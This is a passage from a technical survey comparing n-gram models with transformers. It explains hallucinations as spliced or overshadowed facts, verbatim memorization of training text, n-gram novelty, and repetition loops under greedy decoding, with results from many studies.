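| TriviaQA (from memory) | 77.3% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| NQ-Open (from memory) | 58.8% | 72.7% | 55.2% |
| CoQA (from a supplied passage) | 71.2% | 72.8% | 71.2% |

Raw counts added one or two percentage points on two of the data sets. The large gain on NQ-Open is less impressive than it looks, because on that data set a plain cut-off on the answer's probability already achieved 64.2% and results varied a lot from run to run. The last two columns also include the model's probability for the question. N-gram probabilities, calculated from the same corpus in the classical way, added nothing on any of the three data sets with this classifier.

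Sparsity affected this study too. Sequences of five tokens were less useful than sequences of three or four because they often did not occur even in 1.3 trillion tokens. Answers with very high counts were also often false, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memorized or formulaic phrases.

A more basic problem is that word counts don't measure how often a fact appears. One question is who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, published on 21 February 1848. The token sequence for "Manifesto" occurs about 1.6 million times in the corpus and "Published on Feb" about 13,000 times, but neither number shows how often the corpus names the two authors. To test the singleton theorem on a deployed chatbot, researchers would have to count each fact across all its wordings, in training text that companies rarely release.

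## Do chatbots join true fragments into false statements?

Suppose a bigram model is trained on only two film records, "Anna Reed, drama, 1994, Oslo" and "Ben Cole, drama, 2003, Rome". Each record lists a director, a genre, a year and a city, and each field is one token. The model starts with each director half the time and always continues with "drama". It predicts each token from only the one before it, so after "drama" it produces "1994, Oslo" or "2003, Rome" with equal probability, whoever the director is. Half of the records it generates are false, such as "Anna Reed, drama, 2003, Rome", although every adjacent pair of fields comes from a true record. Bigram models trained on real film records from IMDb invent records in the same way.

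A trigram model avoids this error because it predicts the year from "Anna Reed, drama", but it can only repeat the two records. It also fails if we add a third record, "Carla Diaz, drama, 1994, Lima". After "drama, 1994", its context no longer includes the director, so it gives "Oslo" and "Lima" a probability of one half each.

| Trained on three records | Different records it can generate | Share of output that is false |
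|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 9 | 2/3 |
| Trigram model | 5 | 1/3 |
| Four-gram model | 3 | 0 |

An n-gram model that uses plain counts can switch from one training text to another only where both contain the same n−1 tokens in a row. A larger n leaves fewer such places, and when none are left the model can only copy. All of the model's new sentences come from these switches, so raising n to prevent the false ones also prevents the good ones. Backoff, which shortens the context when the full one isn't in the training text, makes switches possible again. For example, if the director Dana Fox is not in the training text, a trigram model given "Dana Fox, drama" falls back on "drama" and supplies someone else's year and city.

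A chatbot's context usually includes the whole question, so the director's name is still available to it. Yet some chatbot errors look just like splices. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on a method of analysing customers' purchases. One of the references combined surnames from one real paper, the opening words of another paper's title and the name of a real journal, but no such paper exists. Niimi then asked for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and told the model to leave blank any field it was unsure of. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper at all.

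The details were more accurate for papers with more citations (the correlation with the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75). This fits the idea that models combine parts of different records when a record appears too rarely in their training data. But GPT-4.1 also mixed up highly cited papers when their titles and authors overlapped, so rarity can't be the only cause.

### Triggers scattered through the prompt

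Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, trace such errors to subsequences, which are selections of a text's tokens in their original order, whether or not they are adjacent. One of their examples describes a successful singer who was born in New York and never watched *The Lion King*, then breaks off at "He is El". "Elvis Crespo" would fit, since he was born in New York. Olmo-7B, a model with seven billion weights and public training text, tends to produce "Elton John", who was not born there. The subsequence "Lion … King … El" triggers the error. Elton John wrote songs for the film, so mentioning it makes his name more likely, despite the word "never".

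Sun and colleagues measure how strongly a subsequence is associated with a phrase in the output:

association = log [P(phrase in output | subsequence in input) ÷ P(phrase in output)]

If the subsequences act independently, the logarithm of the phrase's probability is its usual value plus the sum of these associations, so each subsequence multiplies the phrase's usual probability by some factor. Suppose the two singers are equally likely to begin with. If "New York … El" multiplies Crespo's probability by 20 and "singer … El" multiplies Elton John's by 5, Crespo becomes four times as likely as Elton John. If the *Lion King* sentence multiplies Elton John's probability by another 10, he becomes 2.5 times as likely as Crespo. Sun and colleagues write that hallucinations arise "when more frequent but non-factual associations outweigh faithful ones".

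The independence assumption can't be exactly right, because every text that contains "New York" also contains "York". The formula is therefore more useful for showing how clues compete than for calculating probabilities.

Sun and colleagues also proved that a transformer's layers can represent subsequences as nearly independent vectors. In this construction, layer l handles subsequences shorter than 2^l tokens. Each layer needs one unit of its small network for every two-token subsequence, so a real network has room for only some of them. As with the proofs about n-grams, training may not find this solution.

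A second result, for a simplified transformer, limits how strongly any one subsequence can influence how the weights are adjusted in training. The limit is proportional to the subsequence's frequency times the gap between the model's average prediction after it and the true share. For example, the limit for a subsequence found in one training example in a thousand, with a gap of 0.01, is about 11 times as high as for one found in one in a million, with a gap of 0.9. Training can therefore keep refining a common association while a rare one stays badly wrong.

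To find what triggers a particular error, Sun and colleagues make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, and record how often the false phrase returns. They then build up a subsequence token by token, keeping the 20 candidates most strongly associated with the error at each length. To test the chosen tokens, they place them among random tokens or in sentences written by another model, and count how often the false phrase returns.

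They tried this on seven kinds of question from HALoGEN, a collection of prompts with automatic fact checks. When the subsequence contained half of the original tokens, the false phrase came back 46.5% of the time in a Llama model with 70 billion weights and 42.5% of the time in Olmo-7B. The best standard methods for ranking the importance of input words scored 19.8% and 27.5%. The new method did better partly because it searches for nearly the same thing that the test measures, while the standard methods look for words that matter within one prompt. The false phrase still returned over 20% of the time when a quarter of the tokens remained and the rest were random, which is more telling than the lead over the standard methods.

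When GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper from its address on a preprint server, it described a different and much more famous paper, which introduced the Adam training method. It still described that paper when most of the request was gibberish and some digits of the address had changed.

For Olmo-7B, the researchers could also search the training text. They calculated what share of the documents containing a trigger also contained the false phrase. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error, which is good evidence that the associations come from the training text. The correlation doesn't show that the associations caused the error in each case, since the same kind of association must also support many correct answers.

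### A popular condition displaces a rarer one

Some questions set two conditions, one of which fits a popular answer much better than the other does. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, Olmo-7B included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) named this problem knowledge overshadowing and showed that it occurs even when all the training statements are true.

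Their follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), measured how the effect depends on popularity. The researchers made up statements from randomly chosen tokens and arranged them in pairs of groups, with the larger group 2 to 100 times the size of the smaller. The statements in a pair of groups shared most of their tokens, but each also had a distinguishing part. Those in the larger group all ended in one answer, and those in the smaller group all ended in another. After training models on these statements, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of statements from the smaller group and recorded how often they produced the larger group's answer. They divided that rate by the rate at which the models gave the same answer when it was correct.

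The resulting error rate R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio P:

R = a × log(P ÷ P₀)

where a and P₀ are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. R rose in the same way with the total length of the prompt relative to its distinguishing part, and with the size of the model. To check these formulas, they further trained existing models, with up to 13 billion weights, on invented facts in ordinary English. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the models tended to answer "Dubai" for all six. The formulas predicted the error rates with an average relative error of 8%.

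The effect of length also appears in chatbots. GPT-4o correctly gave a zero chance of survival to a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, but answered 50% when the prompt described the box and its contents at greater length. DeepSeek-V3, asked who wrote a paper whose title begins "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", named the author of a more famous paper on scaling laws. These are single examples, chosen to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how often it happens. The finding that larger models do worse should also be read with caution, because it comes from statements made of random tokens. A model can't use meaning to tell such statements apart, and using meaning in this way is one of the main strengths of larger models.

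A model can also overlook the distinguishing detail and rely on one that merely tends to go with the answer. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people with attributes such as birth city and employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. The link was like that between a surname ending in "-kov" and a Russian birthplace. The researchers trained models with 100 million to one billion weights on half of the profiles, at values of ρ from 0 to 1. As ρ increased, models of every size recalled fewer facts about the people in their training text. The models also declined fewer questions about people who were not in it, even though they had been trained to answer "I don't know" in such cases.

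This is the same error as in the film records, with a surname in place of "drama". An n-gram model whose training data lacked the full name would also fall back on the surname, because the surname comes last.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-5 and three other models, using short factual questions. As a stand-in for ρ, they took the number of Wikipedia articles mentioning both the subject of the question and the subject of the model's answer, divided by the number mentioning either. When this overlap was larger, the models reported more confidence and gave the same answer more consistently over ten attempts. Common methods for detecting false answers also worked less well. But the overlap is only a rough stand-in, because the subjects of a question and its correct answer often appear together too.

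Wang and colleagues analysed a simple kind of model that has a similar trade-off between splicing and copying. It predicts by averaging over the training examples near a new one. If "near" covers a wide area, the model generalises, but it also picks up misleading correlations and applies them confidently to cases it has never seen. If "near" covers almost no area, the model reproduces its training examples but has no prediction for anything else, so it is easy to find inputs on which it fails. This second case corresponds to the four-gram model that could only repeat its three records.

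An n-gram table contains only statistics about which words occur together, but a transformer can learn more. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that transformers store co-occurrence statistics and usable factual knowledge in different layers. Resetting the upper layers removed the co-occurrence statistics and made it easier for the models to learn usable facts.

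### Backoff or interference?

Overshadowing, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, closely resembles backoff. A prediction that should depend on both the shared words and the distinguishing detail ends up depending on the shared words alone. But n-gram backoff drops the farthest word first, while a transformer can drop a detail anywhere in its context, such as "female" directly before "AI scientists". A transformer can also confuse contexts that are similar only in meaning. It could attribute a Norwegian composer's birthplace to a Danish songwriter even if the sentences about one had no words in common with the sentences about the other.

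Interference is another possible explanation for such confusion. In psychology, the word means that similar memories disrupt each other's recall, even if each is well established. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) describes an equivalent in artificial memories, where two or more stored patterns can combine into a stable, plausible-looking pattern that nobody stored.

Three kinds of evidence could distinguish backoff from interference. If a model backs off, replacing the dropped detail with another shouldn't change its answer, and errors should become rarer as the exact context becomes more common in training. The wrong answer should also be the most popular one for the remaining words. If stored facts interfere, errors should occur even among equally common facts and become more frequent as the facts become more alike. The wrong answers should come from similar items,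 whether or not those items are popular.

By the first test, overshadowing is not complete backoff. Zhang and colleagues also tried a correction that compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the overshadowed word, and favours the tokens that the word makes more likely. If the model had backed off completely, the two sets of probabilities would have been identical and the correction would have had no effect. But it raised the share of correct answers on their artificial statements from 20.8% to 46.8% in a Llama 2 chat model. Without the correction, the word still affected the probabilities, but too weakly to change the answer.

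The formula for popularity also suggests interference. In the smoothing methods used for n-grams, the weight of the shorter context depends on how often the full context occurred, not on how popular its competitors are. Suppose the rarer fact occurs once in training and a smoothed model gives half the weight to the shared words. R would then be 40% at a ratio of 2:1, 48% at 10:1 and 50% at 100:1, so it would level off early. The logarithm in the formula instead rises more between 10:1 and 100:1 than between 2:1 and 10:1. If the formula holds over that range, a popular competitor makes the model more likely to drop a detail, as interference would, and also supplies the answer once the detail is dropped.

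The clearest case of interference comes from an experiment in which all facts were equally popular. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each subject had one attribute for each of 16 relations, comparable to "birthplace" or "occupation". In these networks, a subject's vector is roughly the sum of its attributes' vectors, and a small network picks out the attribute that matches the relation. Vectors of 128 numbers were enough to store every fact. With only 24 to 48 numbers, 78% to 84% of the errors were attributes of the right subject for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% by chance. Some of the other errors came from subjects with similar vectors.

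A trigram table that backed off would do the reverse, dropping the subject and keeping the relation, which would leave all 4,096 attributes equally likely. If the transformer had simply dropped the relation, the subject's 16 attributes would be about equally likely, and on wrong answers the correct attribute would have a median rank of about 9. With vectors of 48 numbers, its median rank was 3, so the network was still using some information about the relation when it erred. However, the facts were random and the networks tiny, and Ravfogel and colleagues leave it to others to test whether large models err this way.

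Some evidence suggests that chatbots join true fragments into false statements. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that training a model on new facts does the most damage to old facts about subjects whose internal representations overlap with those of the new subjects. Facts also interfere with each other inside the prompt, where a lack of training examples can't be the explanation. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) examined about 15,000 errors by 54 models that had to recall one of several values listed for the same item. Fewer than 1% of the errors were values that did not appear in the prompt. Many of the others were values from the wrong place in the list, and in one of the two conditions the models often gave no value at all.

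Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested larger models on facts about real people. Each of their 2,925 questions named two scientists with similar careers and gave a description that fitted both except for one fact, which ruled out one of them. The researchers also asked about that fact separately for each scientist. Guessing between the two scientists would give an error rate of 50%.

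| Error rate | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (little reasoning) | DeepSeek V3.2 (no reasoning) | GPT-5.2 (more reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 23.9% | 37.2% | 10.3% |
| Both separate questions answered correctly | 19.0% | 34.5% | 6.3% |
| Wrong scientist is the more famous | 17.4% | 34.7% | 8.2% |
| Wrong scientist is not the more famous | 34.2% | 41.3% | 13.5% |

For 61% of Claude's errors with this setting, it had answered both separate questions correctly, so it had the facts but did not use them. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the three error rates in the first row fell to 0.2%, 3.4% and zero. Without the profiles, letting Claude reason longer before answering reduced its error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%. A count-based model can't improve this way, because its table gives the same probabilities however long it runs.

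The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. If they were defaulting to whichever scientist is more common in the training text, they should have made more. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from links between particular people and particular institutions, awards or fields, rather than from a general preference for famous names. But a model needs to know the decisive fact about the wrong scientist to rule that person out, and models probably know less about obscure scientists. Errors caused by this ignorance could hide a preference for famous names. A fairer test would compare error rates by fame using only the questions where the model knew both facts.

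## Is verbatim memorization the same as using a very long n-gram?

When an n-gram model's contexts are long enough to be unique, each has only one recorded continuation. Plain counts give that continuation a probability of 1, so the model copies its training text. The four-gram model of Shakespeare copied a line of *King John* this way.

Chatbots sometimes reproduce long passages too, and in this respect they resemble n-gram models with a very large n. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an n-gram model with no limit on n, which makes it possible to check the comparison.

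### The longest match

To predict the next token, infini-gram finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the training text. It then applies the count estimate to that run:

P(next token | prompt) = count of (longest match + next token) ÷ count of (longest match)

Suppose the prompt is "On Tuesday the camel drank". If "the camel drank" occurs twice in the training text, both times before "water", and "Tuesday the camel drank" never occurs, then infini-gram gives "water" a probability of 1. Infini-gram shortens the context only if the context never occurred, whereas Katz's method also shortens it when a particular word never followed it. Infini-gram's choice of context therefore doesn't depend on the next word, and the probabilities add up to 1 without discounts, but words that never followed the chosen context once again get a probability of zero.

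This rule means that when infini-gram generates text by itself, it can only copy. Each new token is a recorded continuation of the current match, so the match grows by one token at every step, and the number of places where it occurs in the training text can't rise. If the prompt is new, the model may start from the wrong document, but it never switches to another one halfway, the way a bigram model does when it splices two film records.

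A table of counts can't hold sequences of every length. For a training text of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token sequences alone would take up 28 terabytes. Infini-gram searches the text itself, using a suffix array. This is a list of all the positions in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "to be or not to be", the order is:

| Position | Text from that position |
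|---|---|
| 6 | be |
| 2 | be or not to be |
| 4 | not to be |
| 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | to be |
| 1 | to be or not to be |

The array stores only the positions. All occurrences of a sequence are next to each other in this order, so a program only has to find the first and the last. Here "to be" takes up the last two rows, so it occurs twice. The program finds the rows by repeatedly halving the part of the list it still has to search, much as people look up a word in a dictionary. A trillion rows take about 40 halvings.

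The text and the array together take seven bytes per token. Liu and colleagues indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine, and counting a sequence of any length took less than 20 milliseconds on average. Their combined indexes cover 5 trillion tokens, two and a half times as many as Google used for its largest n-gram model in 2007.

### How well the longest match predicts

Liu and colleagues tested infini-gram using 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. They first removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. Infini-gram gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a five-gram model built from the same text. The median n was 7, a match of six tokens. When n was 16 or more, accuracy rose above 75%.

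For more than half of the test tokens, the training text contained only one continuation, and that continuation was right 75% of the time. This is a good guess, but the model gave it a probability of 1, which is the kind of bad overconfidence that smoothing is designed to correct.

Infini-gram was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It was poor at recalling facts, such as when it had to produce the first token of a name. Liu and colleagues suspect that it had too little context. Unless the training text states the fact in the same words, the longest match covers only the last few words, which may not include the name of the person the sentence is about.

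They also averaged infini-gram's predictions with those of neural models, which is Jelinek and Mercer's interpolation again. One weight applied where the training text recorded a single continuation and another everywhere else. The table shows perplexity on the test text, where lower is better. (The first two rows use different tokens from the last two, so the two pairs aren't comparable with each other.)

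| Neural model | Alone | With infini-gram |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million weights | 22.86 | 13.58 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion weights | 8.61 | 7.36 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 5.43 | 4.42 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 4.65 | 3.95 |

GPT-Neo had already trained on the Pile, yet looking up exact matches in the Pile still improved its predictions. Its weights therefore did not hold everything that exact matching can find.

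These models date from 2019 to 2023, and the gain generally shrank as models within a family grew, so the figures are weak evidence of how much current models would gain. The mixture also didn't generate text well, despite its lower perplexity. In early trials, infini-gram sometimes predicted irrelevant tokens that took the text off topic. Since then, researchers have used it mainly as a search engine for training text. The tool OLMoTrace uses it to find passages in a model's answer that also occur in the training text. By 2026, one index covered about 6 trillion tokens.

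### Repetition, size and prompt length

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how much of the Pile the GPT-Neo models could reproduce. They chose about 500,000 sequences of 50 to 500 tokens, some occurring only a few times in the Pile and others hundreds of times. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and checked whether greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produced exactly those 50.

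The share of sequences that a model could complete rose almost linearly with the logarithms of the number of copies in the training text, the number of weights, and the length of the prompt. A model ten times as large completed 19 percentage points more. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, completed 33% of the sequences from a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% from a prompt of 450. These shares are high because the sample favoured repeated text. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

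To rule out good guessing as the explanation, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had been trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly number series, repeated tokens and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

Infini-gram gives a passage that occurred once the same probability of 1 as a passage that occurred a thousand times. A longer prompt stops making a difference once it matches only one passage, which usually happens well before 50 tokens. Transformers differ on both points, probably because they have so little storage for each token of training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) trained small transformers on random data, which the models could only memorize, and found that each weight stored about 3.6 bits. If this holds for larger models, one with 8 billion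 weights can store about 29 billion bits. One such model trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it could store about 0.002 bits per token, compared with the 56 that infini-gram uses.

A transformer can keep only a tiny part of its training text word for word. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorize individual passages until they reach capacity. If the training text exceeds that capacity, they store less about individual passages and rely more on general patterns.

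*Hubble* (2025), a set of models trained with and without inserted passages on either 100 or 500 billion tokens, showed that the same passages leave a weaker memory when there is more other text, an effect called dilution. In an n-gram table, adding text doesn't change the entries for contexts that don't appear in it. Memorization in transformers also depends on the kind of text. According to *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), models memorize structurally complex passages less often than simple ones when both have few copies, but the difference almost disappears when there are very many copies.

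Memorization also starts early in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, much of the memorization took place before scores on a grammar test first levelled off. This is earlier than one might expect, since transformers generally move from short contexts to longer ones during training.

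### Differences between model families

Most such studies cover a single family of models. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 base models from six families, with up to 32 billion weights, all trained on public text. They gave each model 32 tokens from its own training text and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly.

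Within every family, larger models memorized more, but the share memorized differed between families by a factor of up to 100. StarCoder, which trained only on program code, reproduced nearly 10% of the sequences, and the first OLMo models reproduced the least. The more capable OLMo 3 reproduced a smaller share than OLMo 2 at the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to OLMo 3's larger training text. The families differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate one cause.

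In most model families, much of the memorized text was code, mathematics and similar text with a strict form. In Pythia, such text made up about 75% of the memorized sequences at every size listed. Ordinary prose rose from 5.5% of the memorized sequences in the model with one billion weights to 8.6% in the one with 12 billion. An n-gram table differs here too, because it stores all kinds of text equally easily.

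Because repetition matters so much, developers remove repeated passages before training, which is called deduplication. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2022 studies that found it effective. In one, models trained on deduplicated text reproduced training text less often, and in the other they leaked much less private information. Deduplication doesn't prevent all memorization, since Carlini and colleagues found that models memorized even some passages with only a few copies. As with the doubled film records, a plain n-gram model could still reproduce a passage after the extra copies were removed.

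### Memorized, but hard to reproduce

When a model's output matches its training text, the model may have guessed well. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training text and 5,000 from articles written later, and gave the model 50 tokens of each. It produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so good guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. It produced the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.74% of the training passages and for only one later passage, which turned out not to be new text.

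Cooper and colleagues then studied whole books, using the version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. For each stretch of 50 tokens in *The Da Vinci Code*, they calculated the probability that the model would produce it when given the preceding 50 tokens. They did the same for a book that the same author published after the model was trained. No stretch of new prose in the later book had a probability above 10⁻²¹, while stretches above that level covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. In another of the four books they tested, the model had memorized almost nothing.

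A probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens corresponds to about 0.38 per token, which is high for prose that is not in the model's training data but far too low for exact copying. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* consisted of stretches the model would probably produce within 100,000 attempts. The rest of the memorized text measurably affected the model's probabilities, but the model would almost never generate it word for word. A transformer can therefore memorize a passage to varying degrees, whereas infini-gram assigns a probability of 1 to any passage with a unique beginning.

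### Copying without a cue

All these tests give the model the start of a training passage, which few users do. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured how often three base models copy without such a cue. The models were Comma, OLMo 3 with 32 billion weights, and a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text. Each model generated 10,000 texts of up to 256 tokens for each kind of prompt, and the researchers searched that model's training text for matches. The table shows how many texts contained a copied run of at least 50 tokens, not counting loops.

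| Prompt | Share with a long copied run |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence absent from the training text | 0.4–0.9% |
| Absent sentence that resembles the training text | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

OLMo 3 has the highest figure. The longest passages it copied without a prompt were mostly coding exercises and code, while Comma's were mostly licences, code and web page templates. The Danish version of Comma has the lowest figure, but its output was mostly in Danish and was compared with its English training text.

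Such boilerplate has many copies, so repetition explains part of the result, but not all of it. When Barmina and colleagues counted only passages that occur once in the training text, Comma still copied slightly more often without a prompt (6.6%) than when prompted with the start of a training document (5.1%).

When prompted with the start of a training document, the model reproduced the document's next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of its outputs. Most of the long runs it copied came from other documents. Infini-gram would almost always have continued the prompt's source document.

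Barmina and colleagues didn't test chatbots, and they warn that post-training could change the rates in either direction. But post-training doesn't reliably remove memorized text. Researchers they cite recovered text of books from commercial models in public use.

### New sequences and new ideas

Another way to study copying is to measure how much of a model's text is new. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-token sequences that do not occur in the training text. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, illustrate this with single letters as tokens. If the training text consists of "hello" and "world" and the model writes "lloyd", the new sequences are one of the five letters ("y"), two of the four pairs ("oy" and "yd"), two of the three triples, and both sequences of four.

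They compared text by the 12-billion-weight version of Pythia to Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was complete. They couldn't use the Pile's test set, because a quarter of its documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set.

| Share of sequences that are new | 2 tokens | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later human text | 5% | 98% | 100% |
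| Pythia | 8% | 93% | 99% |

Pythia produced more new pairs of tokens than people did, yet it also repeated more long sequences from its training text. No plain n-gram model produces this pattern. In a four-gram model without smoothing, for example, every sequence of four tokens or fewer comes from the training text, and only longer ones can be new.

An earlier study, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), found the reverse. In the models' text, 2% to 3% of word pairs were new, compared with 6% in human text, but sequences of more than six words were new more often than in human text. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their own models and training text were larger. Among the Pythia models, too, the larger ones produced less new text.

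How a program picks tokens matters even more than size. When Merrill and colleagues had Pythia generate text at a temperature of 0.5, which makes probable tokens more likely to be chosen, the share of new 10-token sequences fell from 93% to 71%. Infini-gram reports a similar result for Llama 2, whose text under greedy decoding matched longer stretches of the Pile than human text did.

A high novelty score doesn't mean a text contains new ideas. A paraphrase of an old idea can consist entirely of new sequences, and so can nonsense. For example, "drank be" would count as new if smoothing caused a model to generate it.

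*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between novelty and creativity by having 26 professional writers judge expressions in short fiction, half of it from the *New Yorker* and half by OLMo models. An expression counted as creative if it made sense, suited its context and was original. The paper measured novelty by how improbable each expression was under infini-gram's longest-match rule.

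Newer expressions were more likely to be judged creative, but about 91% of the judgments on the newest quarter were "not creative". About a quarter of the creative expressions were less new than average. For example, "Even when you're here, you're not here" consists of common phrases but worked well in its story. Newer expressions were less likely to suit their context in the OLMo models' writing, but not in the human writing. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 described blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". This was among the newest expressions, and a writer judged that it did not suit its context.

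### Near-copies and deleted passages

An n-gram table treats two sequences that differ by one token as separate entries, whereas a transformer combines what it learns from both. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100 invented passages, each 100 tokens long, into books and further trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on those books. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, while others appeared once in the original wording and nine times with some tokens replaced. The researchers then used the model's probabilities to distinguish the inserted passages from similar ones the model had never seen.

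| Copies in the training text | Chance of telling a random pair apart |
|---|---|
| One | 59% |
| Ten, identical | 90% |
| Ten, with 4 tokens replaced in the altered ones | 87% |
| Ten, with 32 tokens replaced in the altered ones | 68% |

With four replacements, the copies still share fairly long runs of tokens, so an n-gram table with a moderate n would also benefit from them. With 32 replacements, about every third token differs and few long runs remain, yet the altered copies still strengthened the model's memory of the original.

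Deduplication often removes only exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, so it misses many near-copies. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences in the Pile also had near-copies with at most four tokens replaced.

A transformer can even complete a passage verbatim when its training text contains no exact copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens and collected the 50-token sequences that the models could complete from the first half. They deleted all exact occurrences of these sequences from the training text and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences.

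When the researchers deleted every stretch that shared five or more tokens in a row with one of the sequences, about 1% of the sequences remained. These were mostly patterns that a model can work out, such as counting in Roman numerals. After the weaker deletion, many of the remaining sequences were famous quotations and other meaningful text. The researchers found near-copies in the training text for every remaining sequence they looked up. They saw no sign that the models had composed any of the passages independently.

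Some people have taken such results to mean that exact reproduction is poor evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues disagree, because a model trained on near-copies of a passage has in effect trained on the passage. The two groups agree on the facts and differ mainly on what should count as being in the training text.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how differently transformers and n-gram models assemble a passage. They continued training models on altered versions of texts that the models had probably never seen. Some versions each contained a short chunk of the text surrounded by random tokens, and the chunks in different versions overlapped. An n-gram model can easily join such chunks if the overlaps are at least n−1 tokens long. The transformers mostly failed to reproduce the text from chunks of 25 tokens, and only some succeeded with chunks of 100. But when the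 altered versions covered the whole text, with about half of the tokens replaced at random, even a model with half a billion weights reproduced the original word for word.

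## Why does generated text fall into loops or lose rare words?

A language model can copy from its own output as well as from its training text, and sometimes repeats the same few words until the program cuts it off. An n-gram model that always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) provably does this unless the text ends first.

An n-gram model predicts each token from only the last n−1 tokens, and a vocabulary of V tokens allows at most V^(n−1) such contexts. Given a fixed rule for ties, greedy decoding always continues a context with the same token. Text that runs for more than V^(n−1) steps must therefore repeat a context. The model then makes the same choices as before, so the stretch between the two occurrences repeats forever. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) uses this argument to work out which texts greedy n-gram models can keep producing. Smoothing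 and backoff don't prevent the loop, because the prediction still depends only on those n−1 tokens.

With greedy decoding, the bigram model trained on "I am Sam" and two other sentences can either stop or loop, depending on how ties are broken. The output starts with "I am". After "am", "Sam" and the end marker each have a probability of 1/2. After "Sam", "I" and the end marker also have a probability of 1/2 each. If ties go to the end marker, the text stops at "I am". If ties go to the word, the text repeats "I am Sam" without end. Random draws would soon break this loop, since each further round has a probability of only 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/6.

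### Contexts that never recur

A transformer's context includes everything written so far. It grows by one token at each step, so the same context never comes up twice and the proof fails. (Real transformers have a maximum context length, which makes the number of contexts finite. But with 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000, that number has about 4,700 digits, so the proof has no practical force.)

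Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, limited 17 neural networks to the context a trigram model uses, the last two tokens. Each model decoded greedily from 96 random starting pairs. In eight of the models, 33% to 100% of runs ended up repeating a single token forever, such as the newline. When six models were tested with the last 16 tokens instead, such endings disappeared in four of them. Those runs must still reach a cycle eventually, because the number of possible contexts is finite, but the cycle must be longer than one token.

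A longer memory introduces a new cause of loops, even though it should help with the loops that a short memory causes. N-gram engineers had already built this new cause into some of their models.

### Cache models and self-reinforcement

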